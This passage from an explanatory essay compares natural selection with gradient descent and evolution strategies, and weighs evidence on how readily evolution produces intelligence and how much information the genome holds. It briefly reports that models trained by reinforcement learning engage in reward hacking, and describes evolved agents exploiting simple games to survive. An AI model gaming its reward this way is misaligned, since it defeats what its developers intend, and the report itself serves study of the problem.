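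Training a real model differs from the process in this result in two ways. Developers do not normally add the noise that the proof requires. Also, one run corresponds to only one lineage, and recovering the whole population takes many runs, each weighted by its lineage's accumulated fitness. Grimmer's example of a maze illustrates the difference. The corridors all have the same fitness, and the exit leads to higher fitness. Plain gradient ascent does not move inside a corridor because the slope there is zero, but a large population spreads along the corridors by mutation until some of its members find the exit.

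### The dispute over "equivalence"

A similar proof by Oly Sourbut provoked a long argument on an online forum about AI alignment. In Sourbut's simplest model, a parent splits into two offspring, random mutations separate them, and the fitter one has the better chance of becoming the next parent. A mutation and its exact opposite are equally likely to arise, but the one that points uphill is likelier to survive. Sideways movements cancel out, so the average step follows the gradient. The proof requires six conditions:

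1. Fitness depends on the genome alone, in a fixed way.
2. The genome is a fixed number of continuous quantities.
3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are vanishingly small.
5. The population consists of one or two individuals.
6. Organisms do not mix their genes.

Sourbut stressed that none of these is entirely true in nature, and sketched a second version without the last two. In that version, a population of any size mixes its genes so thoroughly that each mutation eventually spreads to every member or dies out.

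One critic accepted that the average step follows the gradient but denied that this makes evolution equivalent to stochastic gradient descent. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from the data. If every example that raises one weight also raises another, the two weights will move together even when their average slope is zero, whereas blind mutation moves them independently. The size of the step also follows a different rule. Another objection was that the result is almost guaranteed. If mutations are tiny and have no preferred direction, only the slope distinguishes one direction from another, so nearly any local search will appear to follow it.

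Sourbut replied that a varying environment could produce correlated noise, and that practitioners use many optimisers with different noise and step sizes without thinking of them as different in kind. The critic answered that developers keep inventing optimisers because those differences matter.

The critic is right that "equivalence" is too strong a word, since a reader would expect the details to match. Sourbut's result does support the weaker claim that selection under these conditions is systematic hill-climbing, even though each mutation is blind. That claim may be enough for some purposes, but it can't be used to predict how fast a model will learn or which of several equally good solutions it will reach. Sourbut later wrote that specific evidence about AI systems will usually override anything inferred from natural selection.

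### Selection against needless complexity

Natural selection and machine learning also share some mathematics concerning overfitting, which happens when a model learns chance patterns in its training data that do not hold elsewhere. A model with many adjustable parameters can overfit easily, but training often discourages this even when the objective does not penalise complexity, an effect called implicit regularisation.

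In *Fitness and Overfitness*, Rappeport and Nitzan (2025) looked for the same effect in natural selection. They relied on a mathematical equivalence: a type's share of a population changes by the same formula as a hypothesis's probability in Bayesian updating, with fitness in place of the likelihood. In their simulations, each organism was a function that turned an environmental cue, such as temperature, into a trait. Some functions had more parameters than others, but there was no direct penalty for having more parameters.

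In any one generation, the fittest organism usually came from the most complex class. But it was a different organism each time, because complex functions fit the chance conditions of that generation. Over many generations, the class whose complexity matched the environment's took over. Simpler classes did best at first, and they kept their advantage for longer in environments that changed often.

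The simulations began with every level of complexity already present and had no mutation, so they do not explain how complex organisms arise. They do bear on the capability argument. Selection keeps complicated ways of responding to the environment only where they give an advantage, so a broad criterion is not enough without a demanding environment.

### Evolution strategies

Engineers have built methods that lie between natural selection and gradient descent. An evolution strategy keeps one central set of weights. At each step, it makes a number of copies, adds different random noise to each, and scores them all. It then moves the central weights towards the noise that scored well and away from the noise that scored badly:

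new weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × noise) ÷ noise scale

The earlier example shows why this works. Two copies of the starting value 3, shifted to 3.1 and 2.9, have log-fitnesses of −1.805 and −2.205. Dividing the difference of 0.4 by the distance of 0.2 gives 2, the slope at 3, without calculus. With many weights and many copies, the average of score times noise is the covariance of the two, which is also the first term of the Price equation. Like natural selection, the method needs only the scores of variants. Unlike organisms, the variants have no descendants. The program discards them after each step and sets how much variation to create for the next.

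Until recently, engineers thought the method hopeless for large language models because there were too many weights to search at random. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied it to every weight of pretrained models with up to eight billion weights, using only 30 copies of the model per step. The task was to combine numbers into a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 (one answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50). The table gives the percentage of correct answers, alongside the best result from two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO.

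| Model | Before | Best reinforcement learning | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

This is one narrow task, but the result is surprising given the tiny odds of guessing a good direction among billions. Pretraining probably explains it, by leaving the model where many different changes to the weights improve the answers. Training from scratch took far more copies. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made the method about a hundred times faster for large models by giving the noise a simpler structure. They then pretrained a small language model with as many as 1,048,576 copies per step. The model needed 3.40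 bits to predict each byte of new text, compared with 3.58 for a different kind of network trained by ordinary gradient descent. Both models were weak (blind guessing takes 8 bits), but the experiment showed that pretraining is possible without computing a gradient.

Sarkar and colleagues also proved that the update converges to the true gradient as the number of weights grows, as long as the noise shrinks faster than one divided by the square root of that number. For a billion weights, one divided by the square root is about 1/32,000. This is a version of the condition in the worked example, where selection and gradient ascent agreed only when the variance was small.

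With larger noise, an evolution strategy improves the average score of a whole cloud of variants, which can lead to a different result. Qiu and colleagues report that their models were less prone than those trained by reinforcement learning to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way nobody intended. They suggest that a trick is harder to exploit if it has to work for the whole cloud. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), a follow-up on the faster version, cites a conference paper by Hoy, Wang and Pan that compares evolution strategies with GRPO. That paper's title, "Matching accuracy, different geometry", suggests that the two methods can reach similar scores by changing the weights in different ways.

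### What the equivalence leaves out

The largest omission is sexual reproduction, which gives each child a new mixture of its parents' genes and breaks up combinations that worked well together. Selection therefore acts mostly on a gene's average effect across many combinations. Gradient descent, by contrast, keeps all the weights together and adjusts each one based on the current values of the others. Grimmer avoids the problem by restricting the proof to asexual organisms. Sourbut's second version allows mixing, but only by assuming that mutations are too small to affect one another.

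Genes are also discrete. Each position in DNA holds one of four letters, with nothing in between, so it has no slope. Grimmer answers that the mathematics of inherited traits has always treated those traits as continuous. This is reasonable for a trait like height, which many genes affect slightly, but less so for a single mutation with a large effect, such as the sickle-cell variant.

The proofs also do not cover fitness that depends on rivals, as in the example of bushes and trees, where following the fitness gradient leaves every plant worse off.

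Training and natural selection also differ in how efficiently they find the slope. A training program calculates the gradient for every weight at once, with a few times the computation needed to run the network. In a population, the only information about the slope comes from births and deaths. Suppose that individuals leave one surviving offspring on average, with as much variation as pure chance would produce, and that one variant has a 1 per cent advantage over another. It would take about 80,000 carriers of each variant for the advantage to stand out clearly from chance in a single generation (at twice the standard error). Selection can build up a small advantage over many generations, but drift may remove the variant first.

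This comparison supports the capability argument. Where the proofs apply, gradient descent can do whatever selection does by improving a population step by step, and engineers get the same information far more efficiently. The comparison does not show how many steps general intelligence takes, or whether a smooth path leads there.

The mathematics supports the motivation argument much less, because it applies whatever the parameters encode. A language model's weights hold what the model has learned, whereas the foraging animal's genes shape only how it learns. One participant in the forum debate argued on these grounds that developers can shape a model's behaviour far more directly than evolution shaped human minds. Sourbut thought "directly" was too strong, because developers often work through a reward model, but agreed that a genome resembles the settings of a learning process more than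 it resembles a finished mind. Two processes can follow the same gradient and still produce systems with different goals if one adjusts the goals themselves and the other adjusts only how an animal acquires them.

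## Does human evolution show that a broad objective can produce general intelligence?

Human evolution shows that a broad objective can produce general intelligence, because it has done so once. It does not show how often the process would succeed or how much computation it would take to repeat. Few people dispute the first three premises of the capability argument. The fourth premise, that enough search would succeed again, is the weak point because it rests on a single success.

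### A sample made up of successes

Shulman and Bostrom object that nobody could have observed evolution failing to produce intelligence. They compare the hypothesis that most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence with the hypothesis that workable designs for intelligence are so rare that only one such planet in 10^1000 does. Under either hypothesis, anyone who asks how likely intelligence is to evolve will find that it evolved on their own planet. Similarly, someone who meets only lottery winners can't work out the odds from the fact that all of them won.

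If the second hypothesis is true, both older forms of the capability argument fail. A single rerun of evolution on a computer would almost certainly not produce intelligence, and the fact that a blind process produced it on Earth would not be evidence that engineers could do so easily.

How much this objection matters depends on what people may infer from their own existence, and philosophers disagree about that. Shulman and Bostrom work through the two main rules for such inferences with an example. A coin toss decides whether ten people will exist (heads) or a thousand (tails), each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms.

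- The Self-Sampling Assumption tells you to reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as all the people in the rooms. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. After tails, only one person in a hundred is. Heads is therefore a hundred times as likely as tails.
- The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails produces a hundred times as many people, which cancels the first effect and leaves heads and tails equally likely.

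The two rules give very different answers when applied to evolution. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, with evolved intelligent beings as the group, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. The fact that humans evolved therefore doesn't favour either hypothesis, and the objection stands. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis rise by a factor of 10^1000, because it implies that many more observers like us exist. That factor is so large that even evidence favouring the second hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference.

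That second result saves the capability argument, but the reasoning has serious drawbacks. It answers a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. The same rule makes people certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like themselves, provided they gave the idea any definite chance to begin with. Shulman and Bostrom note that defenders of the rule may accept such conclusions. People who reject the rule need evidence from Earth's history that the selection effect has not distorted.

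### Octopuses and crows

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same ability, provides some evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. The selection effect guarantees that every step needed for human intelligence happened at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of them happened in other lineages.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed large central nervous systems, memory and tool use. The line that led to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a captive crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line separated about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Because these separate lines all produced fairly clever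 animals, getting there from a simple nervous system probably didn't require extraordinary luck.

Shulman and Bostrom identify several gaps in this evidence. Octopus brains might work in a way that could never be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program can't be extended to other tasks. All these animals also inherited neurons from the same ancestor, so neurons may have been a very lucky accident. No other lineage has reached the human level, though this is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans already occupy the niche of the dominant tool-user, and all the other hominids are extinct.

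### The timing of the steps

The dates of evolutionary events provide a second kind of evidence. Robin Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, imagines people who have one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The easiest lock takes about half a minute on average and the hardest a hundred hours. Among the very few people who succeed, the hard locks all take roughly the same time, because a long delay on any of them would have used up the hour. The time left over also averages about as long as one hard lock took. A successful person with plenty of time left therefore probably faced few hard locks.

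In the evolutionary version, a "hard step" is one that would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing *n* such steps in a time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may have 1.1 billion habitable years left, which makes a window of 5.6 billion. Among planets where intelligence evolves within such a window, the share where it appears as early as it did here is therefore:

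(4.5 ÷ 5.6)ⁿ

The share is 52 per cent with three hard steps, about 21 per cent with seven (the figure Hanson obtained), about 1 per cent with twenty, and less than one in a billion with a hundred. So human ancestors can't have needed hundreds of hard steps. Under the model, it is also unlikely that more than one hard step fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

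However, the model limits only the number of hard steps, not their difficulty, so a single step could still be improbable enough to make intelligence as rare as the second hypothesis implies. The physicist Brandon Carter used the dates to argue that intelligence is rare. The time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence has no obvious connection with how long a planet stays habitable, so the two are unlikely to be similar. If the typical time were much shorter, intelligence should have appeared early in Earth's history. It appeared late, so the typical time is probably much longer, and intelligence arose on Earth by luck.

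Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the Self-Sampling Assumption gives the fourth premise mixed and perhaps moderate support. The support is strongest for the period after nervous systems appeared, which matters most to engineers because they don't have to recreate the cell to build an AI system. If the unlikely step was the origin of life, intelligence could be extremely rare in the universe and still be fairly easy to build.

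### The cost of rerunning evolution

Even if evolution would succeed again, the search might need more computing than anyone will ever have. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing needed by counting neurons. They assumed 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, about as many as a fruit fly has, which gives 10^24 neurons, and multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals. Simulating 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution within one year would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed each simulated neuron is. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10^16.

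These figures are in operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the totals for a year are between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations. The low end seems to be a thousand times too small. The least demanding neuron model that Shulman and Bostrom list needs about one operation per second, so simulating 10^25 neurons at a billion times their natural speed would take 10^34 operations per second. That would raise the low-end total to 3 × 10^41 operations.

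Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate as part of a forecast of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that could change the economy as a whole. She called it the evolution anchor. Animals with neurons have existed for about 600 million years, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She took the average ancestor to be about as complex as a nematode, a small worm whose nervous system she put at 10,000 operations per second, and assumed that 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment:

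10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 operations per second = 10^41 operations

Later writers disagree about what Cotra's figure was. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) gives it as 10^45, but her report gives 10^41, as does Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Their table of criticisms attributes 10^45 to a separate calculation by Ege Erdil, who converted the solar energy reaching Earth into computation at the highest efficiency that physics allows. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced that efficiency with that of a human brain or a whole human body, and got upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40. Both are close to Cotra's figure, given how rough the inputs are.

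The table compares these estimates with the computation used to train AI.

| | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom's range as published | 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 |
| Evolution, Cotra | 10^41 |
| Evolution, Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bounds | 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 |
| Evolution, Erdil's solar energy estimate | 10^45 |
| Largest known AI training run (Grok 4) | 5 × 10^26 |
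| One human brain from birth to about age 32, Cotra | 10^24 |

The Grok 4 figure comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends. Some newer models may have used more computation. Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, speculates that Anthropic used about 10^27 operations for Claude Mythos. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less, under 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning.

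By Cotra's estimate, training Grok 4 took as much computation as all the animals on Earth performed in about 50 seconds of evolution, and evolution as a whole took 200 trillion times as much. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, a training run would match evolution in about twenty years.

The estimates that count neurons all leave out the computation needed to simulate a world for the animals to live in. Simulating the Earth molecule by molecule would raise the total to about 10^60. Selection effects could also raise it, and Erdil suggests adding up to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in case Earth was lucky.

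There are stronger reasons to expect the true requirement to be lower. Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Clever animals also need more food and grow more slowly because of their brains, so selection often worked against them. Cotra adds that population sizes depend on how many animals a habitat can feed, not on how many an efficient search would need. Shulman and Bostrom thought that engineers could save many orders of magnitude of computation, but could not say whether it would be 5, 10 or 25. That range is too wide for the estimate of evolution's computation to show whether a rerun is practical.

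### What the 2020 forecast got wrong

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 per cent, alongside other estimates based on the size of the brain, a human lifetime of learning and the information in the genome. She also thought it about 90 per cent likely that computation on evolution's scale, or less, would be enough with the methods of 2020, so the anchor was close to her upper limit.

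Her forecast combined these requirements with the expected growth in computing power, and put human-level AI around the 2050s. Alexander thinks that date is no longer plausible. He says the forecast was right that progress would come from larger training runs, and nearly right about how fast spending would grow and prices fall. He says its main mistake was to underestimate algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. Cotra expected methods to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200 per cent. She had based her estimate mostly on one study of image recognition, and warned that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

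Combined with growth in computing, the forecast implied that effective computation would increase 3.6-fold a year, but it actually increased 10.7-fold. Compounded over six years, the first rate multiplies effective computation by about 2,200 and the second by about 1.5 million. With the corrected figures, a later version of the model predicts human-level AI in 2030.

The choice of anchors mattered much less. Alexander reports that removing all of them except a brain-sized model that plans over hours or days hardly changes the result. Cotra misjudged how fast people can improve on a given search method, the same rate that Shulman and Bostrom had been unable to estimate. No one could have learned this rate from the evolutionary record, because no engineers were working to improve natural selection.

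### Is reward enough?

A separate argument for broad objectives does not rely on evolution's scale. *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as helping an agent maximise reward in its environment. One example is a squirrel that is rewarded for avoiding hunger. To do this well all year, it has to recognise nuts, climb, remember where it buried its stores, and keep other squirrels from stealing them. A single simple reward can therefore require perception, memory and social skill, as long as the environment is rich enough.

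The four researchers conjectured that a sufficiently powerful reinforcement learning agent in a rich environment could develop general intelligence in this way. They treated reproductive success as one possible reward among many, which makes natural selection a special case of their hypothesis.

Critics disputed that one number is enough. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues argued that animals and people balance conflicting aims, such as food and safety, and that combining these into a single score loses information an agent needs when priorities change. They also thought it dangerous to build powerful systems that maximise one number. Another group, which included Precup and Singh themselves, proved that the usual kind of reward can't express some tasks, such as "always move in the same direction, whichever it is". If every step to the left earns as much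 as every step to the right, an agent that switches between them scores as well as one that keeps going the same way.

These objections concern which goals a reward can express. For the capability argument, the larger gap is that the hypothesis does not specify how much experience an agent needs. The 2021 paper offered no guarantee about this, so it has the same problem with the word "enough". An agent that needed 10^41 operations to become intelligent would confirm the hypothesis but have no practical use.

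In 2025, Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, arguing that AI systems trained on human writing were running short of good new text and could not easily go beyond what people already know. They predicted that future systems would learn mostly from the results of their own actions, over months or years, with rewards taken from measurements of the world, such as exam results or a person's heart rate. Their main example was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for proving mathematical statements. It started from about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error with a program that checks proofs.

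In this version, the system no longer has to learn everything from reward. AlphaProof began with human knowledge, and the rewards that Silver and Sutton propose can also be adjusted. A user might ask to get fitter, and a neural network would choose which measurements to reward, then revise its choice if the user was unhappy with the result. This partly answers critics who want room for several aims, but the system then depends on people's judgement as well as on measurements of the world.

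### Organisms that only have to survive

Researchers have also tested the broadest criterion directly, by building artificial worlds in which programs reproduce and die. The results so far are modest.

In the computer world Avida, short programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. In 2003, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami published *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, in which programs earned extra processor time by performing logical operations on numbers. The hardest of the nine operations, testing digit by digit whether two numbers match, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. In another 50 populations, only this operation earned extra time, and it never evolved.

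The programs in the first group could build the difficult ability from easier ones that had already earned rewards. This is good evidence for Shulman and Bostrom's idea that a smooth path makes intelligence easier to find. But the experimenters created that path by choosing which abilities to reward, so Avida is not a pure test of survival.

*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidgall and Hays, 2021) came closer to a broad objective. Its organisms were small neural networks in a row of 32 cells. At every moment, each living organism had some chance of placing a slightly altered copy of itself in an empty neighbouring cell. Organisms earned no reward, but those that lived longer left more copies.

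In the first task, an organism had to balance a pole on a moving cart and died if the pole fell. The first 200 organisms lasted about 100 time steps on average. Soon after the 300th, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants filled the row. The researchers then turned several video games into matters of life and death, with these results:

- **Pong.** An organism died if it let the ball past. The population found a spot where the paddle could stay still while the computer opponent returned the ball to it forever.
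- **Space Invaders.** The game, and the organism's life, ended when the last alien died. Organisms shot all the aliens except one and spent the rest of the game dodging it.
- **Boxing.** In one version, a single punch was fatal. Organisms stood in a corner and punched constantly, which made the opponent back away without ever hitting them.

When organisms had to touch a target with a robot arm to gain energy, they whirled the arm through every possible position. They moved carefully only after the researchers made movement use up energy.

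Schmidgall and Hays describe these solutions as creative and intelligent. They are ingenious, but they also show the weakness of survival as an objective. The organisms found the easiest way to stay alive in a small world, and after that nothing pushed them to learn more. For example, an organism that can live forever by holding a paddle still does not need to understand Pong any better.

A larger world might maintain selection pressure. *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026) describes a project at Harvard University's Kempner Institute in which Aaron Walsman, Joseph Bejjani and colleagues let tens of thousands of agents evolve over millions of time steps. One of the worlds is a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 squares. Agents have to find food and water, avoid hazards and reproduce. Each has a small neural network that changes only by mutation when the agent has offspring,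 so no agent learns during its life.

The team varied the agents' senses and the size of the world. Where food and water lay far apart, agents with better senses, such as an internal compass, reliably evolved to travel long distances between them. Better senses also affected whether agents evolved to attack each other for resources. The same abilities sometimes appeared in small worlds, but early accidents or harmful mutations could wipe them out. Large populations recovered from such setbacks.

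Walsman hopes that still larger worlds will produce something like an octopus or a bird, but says nobody yet knows what that would take. Travelling between food and water is far from general intelligence. But each of these simulations runs on a single graphics processor, so their limited results are weak evidence about what survival alone could achieve on a larger scale. The results do suggest that the size and variety of the environment matter as much as the breadth of the criterion.

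### What present AI adds

Engineers have already managed with much less computation than evolution used. *Understanding AI* reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

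Claude got its mathematical ability from pretraining and reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems and write code. Both stages use far less computation than rerunning evolution would. Even if training the model behind the proof took a thousand times as much computation as training Grok 4, Cotra's estimate for evolution would still be 200 billion times larger.

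So general intelligence can be produced with fewer resources than evolution used. This makes the capability argument's conclusion more credible and the argument itself less necessary. In 2012, the human brain was the only example of a general problem-solver, and people had to ask whether it had evolved by a fluke. Gradient descent on text now produces capable AI systems, and it works even if human evolution was a one in 10^1000 accident.

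The comparison also understates evolution's contribution. Claude learned from text written by people, whose brains natural selection had already shaped, so part of the work of producing its abilities was done before training began. Present AI therefore shows that broad objectives can produce very general abilities when a system starts from a record of human thought, but it is much weaker evidence that a broad objective would be enough without one. The organisms in the survival experiments had no such record to learn from, and the most advanced of them can find their way to water.

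## How much of what evolution learned fits in the genome?

Animals inherit DNA that selection has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. A genome has a fixed number of letters, and selection can improve only a few of them in each generation. Under either limit, the genome holds far too little information to describe a human brain, so genes must build brains from general rules and leave the rest to learning.

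### Room for a brain

The human genome has about 3 billion bases. Each is one of four letters, so it can hold 2 bits, which gives a total of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Most of the genome seems to have little function. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) puts the share under detectable selection at less than 15 per cent, or at most about 110 megabytes. A base in that share usually holds less than 2 bits, because several sequences can do the same job. Regions where selection is too weak to detect could still add a considerable amount in total. All these figures include the information needed to build the whole body, including the liver and skin.

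A human brain has about 10^11 neurons joined by some 10^14 connections, called synapses. In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) calculates that listing where every synapse leads would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, because picking out one neuron among 10^11 takes about 37 bits. That is about 600,000 times what the whole genome can hold. *Lost in translation* uses a more lenient count of one bit per synapse, which gives 10^14 bits, still about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

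A small animal's genome has room to specify all of its neural wiring. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of which neurons connect to which needs only about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold 200 million bits. The human genome is only about 30 times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has over 300 million times as many neurons.

Rules take up much less space than lists. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" wires up a grid of any size. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) compares the genome to the narrow middle layer of an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to squeeze pictures, such as pictures of horses, into a few numbers and then rebuild them. It can also draw a new horse from such numbers, although no single number stands for a leg. Similarly, no stretch of DNA is a plan of a body part. DNA mostly affects which molecules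 a cell makes and which of them stick together, and the growing embryo turns this into an animal. Much of this process depends on the physics and chemistry of cells, which the genome does not have to encode. The genome's size therefore limits how many details genes can specify one by one, but not how complicated the finished brain can be.

### Bits per generation

Suppose each pair of parents has four offspring and two survive. If survival depended entirely on genes, these deaths would answer one yes-or-no question about which genes work better, which is one bit of information. In general, if a fraction *p* of offspring survive, a generation supplies at most:

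−log₂(*p*) bits

In an example from Yudkowsky's essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, two parents have 16 children and two of the children survive. One child in eight survives, so selection can add at most 3 bits of information per generation. The true figure would be lower because some children die by accident.

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result for sexual populations in a 2003 textbook. In his model, a population that varies only by mutation gains at most about one bit per generation. If parents also mix their genes, the population gains on the order of √*G* bits per generation, where *G* is the size of the genome in bits.

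The difference comes from the variety that mixing creates. Imagine a genome with 10,000 positions, each with a better and a worse variant that are equally common and thoroughly mixed. Individuals have 5,000 better variants on average, give or take about 50. If only the top half breed, the average in the next generation rises by about 40. With a million positions, the spread is 500 and the rise is 400, so a genome a hundred times as long improves ten times as fast. This result requires random mating and perfect selection, as *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* points out. The result also assumes that every position adds to fitness independently, which is unrealistic for living things.

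Hledík and colleagues later proved a more general limit:

most information gained per generation = *k* × *N* × *C*

*N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual organisms and 2 where selection acts on both parents. *C* measures how much fitness varies and is the average of *w* log₂ *w* across the population, where *w* is relative fitness. If a fraction *p* survive and breed equally, each survivor has relative fitness 1/*p*, and *C* equals −log₂(*p*). The older limit is therefore *C* alone, and the general limit is *k* × *N* times higher.

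A population comes near the higher limit only if selection on each position is weak. When selection is strong, much of the variation in fitness speeds up a variant's spread rather than making that spread more likely. In one of the team's simulations, selection acted weakly on 1,000 positions at once. Each position ended up with the better variant about two thirds of the time, which amounts to only 0.088 bits per position, or 88 bits in total.

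For humans, Hledík and colleagues consider a hypothetical population of 10,000 with a *C* of 0.03, which allows a gain of 600 bits per generation. They doubt that our ancestors gained information this fast, because some selection was probably strong and some later reversed direction.

We can apply these rates to the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees, or 240,000 generations at 25 years each.

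| Assumption | Bits per generation | Total over 240,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Half of offspring survive | 1 | 30 kilobytes |
| One in eight survives | 3 | 90 kilobytes |
| Hypothetical human case of Hledík and colleagues | 600 | 18 megabytes |
| MacKay's √*G*, for the whole genome | about 77,000 | The full 750 megabytes, after a third of the time |

The bottom row is an upper limit for an idealised population, and nobody thinks that selection has perfected every base in human DNA. The top row does not hold for sexual populations under weak selection, though it is often quoted as a law. The true figure could be anywhere between 30 kilobytes and a few megabytes, and even a few megabytes would be very little information to account for the differences between a human brain and a chimpanzee's.

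Copying errors might impose a further limit, since selection has to remove harmful mutations as fast as they arise. Yudkowsky therefore argued that the meaningful part of the human genome could be no larger than 25 megabytes, but that limit is doubtful. An addendum to Yudkowsky's essay reports that a simulation of a sexual population did not match the predicted result. Wei Dai rewrote the program and got figures that, if they hold generally, would allow the entire genome to be meaningful. Hledík and colleagues also find that weak selection with mixing can maintain far more information than older theories allowed.

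### Words heard and bits stored

In *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, Grimmer estimates how much language was available for evolution to learn from. An unbroken line of parents and children who heard 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would have heard 730 billion words in total. The language model GPT-3, released in 2020, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Grimmer finds it a remarkable coincidence that language models began to succeed at about this scale.

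The two quantities are similar, but very little of what the lineage's members heard could have reached their genes. A hundred thousand years is about 4,000 generations. At one bit per generation, that is 500 bytes, or about eighty words of plain text. People in the lineage heard some 180 million words for every bit. The higher rate of 600 bits per generation implies an even smaller share, because it applies to a population of 10,000 people, who together heard about 3 billion words per bit.

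Nobody inherits the words their parents learned, but a trait that makes any language easier to learn can spread. Grimmer wants researchers to imitate this. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training language models on small amounts of text, allows 100 million words in total, to match the amount people learn from. Grimmer would instead let contestants shape the learner with data on an evolutionary scale, and limit only how much text the learner then gets in a new language.

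A training run has no such gap between what the system is trained on and what it can store. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast natural selection, which could add a handful of bits to our ancestors' genomes in a generation, with gradient descent, which adjusts every parameter on each batch of text.

The number of parameters exaggerates the difference, because training can change every parameter without storing something new in each. A fairer comparison uses the loss. A model's loss on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave the right token, and the limit on selection has the same formula. If *p* is one in eight, the token carries 3 bits, as much as a generation in which one child in eight survives. Much of that information is chance and teaches the model nothing useful, just as many deaths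 are accidents. But Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens. If only one in ten thousand taught it a single bit, it would have gained about 70 megabytes, nearly four times the generous estimate for 6 million years of human evolution. It also has more room to store what it learns, since its 32 billion weights, at two bytes each, take up 64 gigabytes, about 85 times the capacity of the human genome.

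### The genomic bottleneck

Zador argues that the small size of the genome affects what kind of brain evolves. He points out that animals can do a lot with little or no learning. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. The genome must encode these abilities, but it is too small to specify every connection in the brain, so it must encode compact rules for wiring the brain instead. Zador calls this compression the genomic bottleneck.

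Zador suggests that the bottleneck may be useful, because a small genome leaves less room for overfitting and so may favour wiring rules that work in many settings. The parts of the cortex that handle sight and hearing, for example, are wired in much the same way. He notes that a larger genome was possible, since the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as long as ours. The lungfish is weak evidence that a short genome is an advantage, because extra DNA holds extra information only if selection can put it there.

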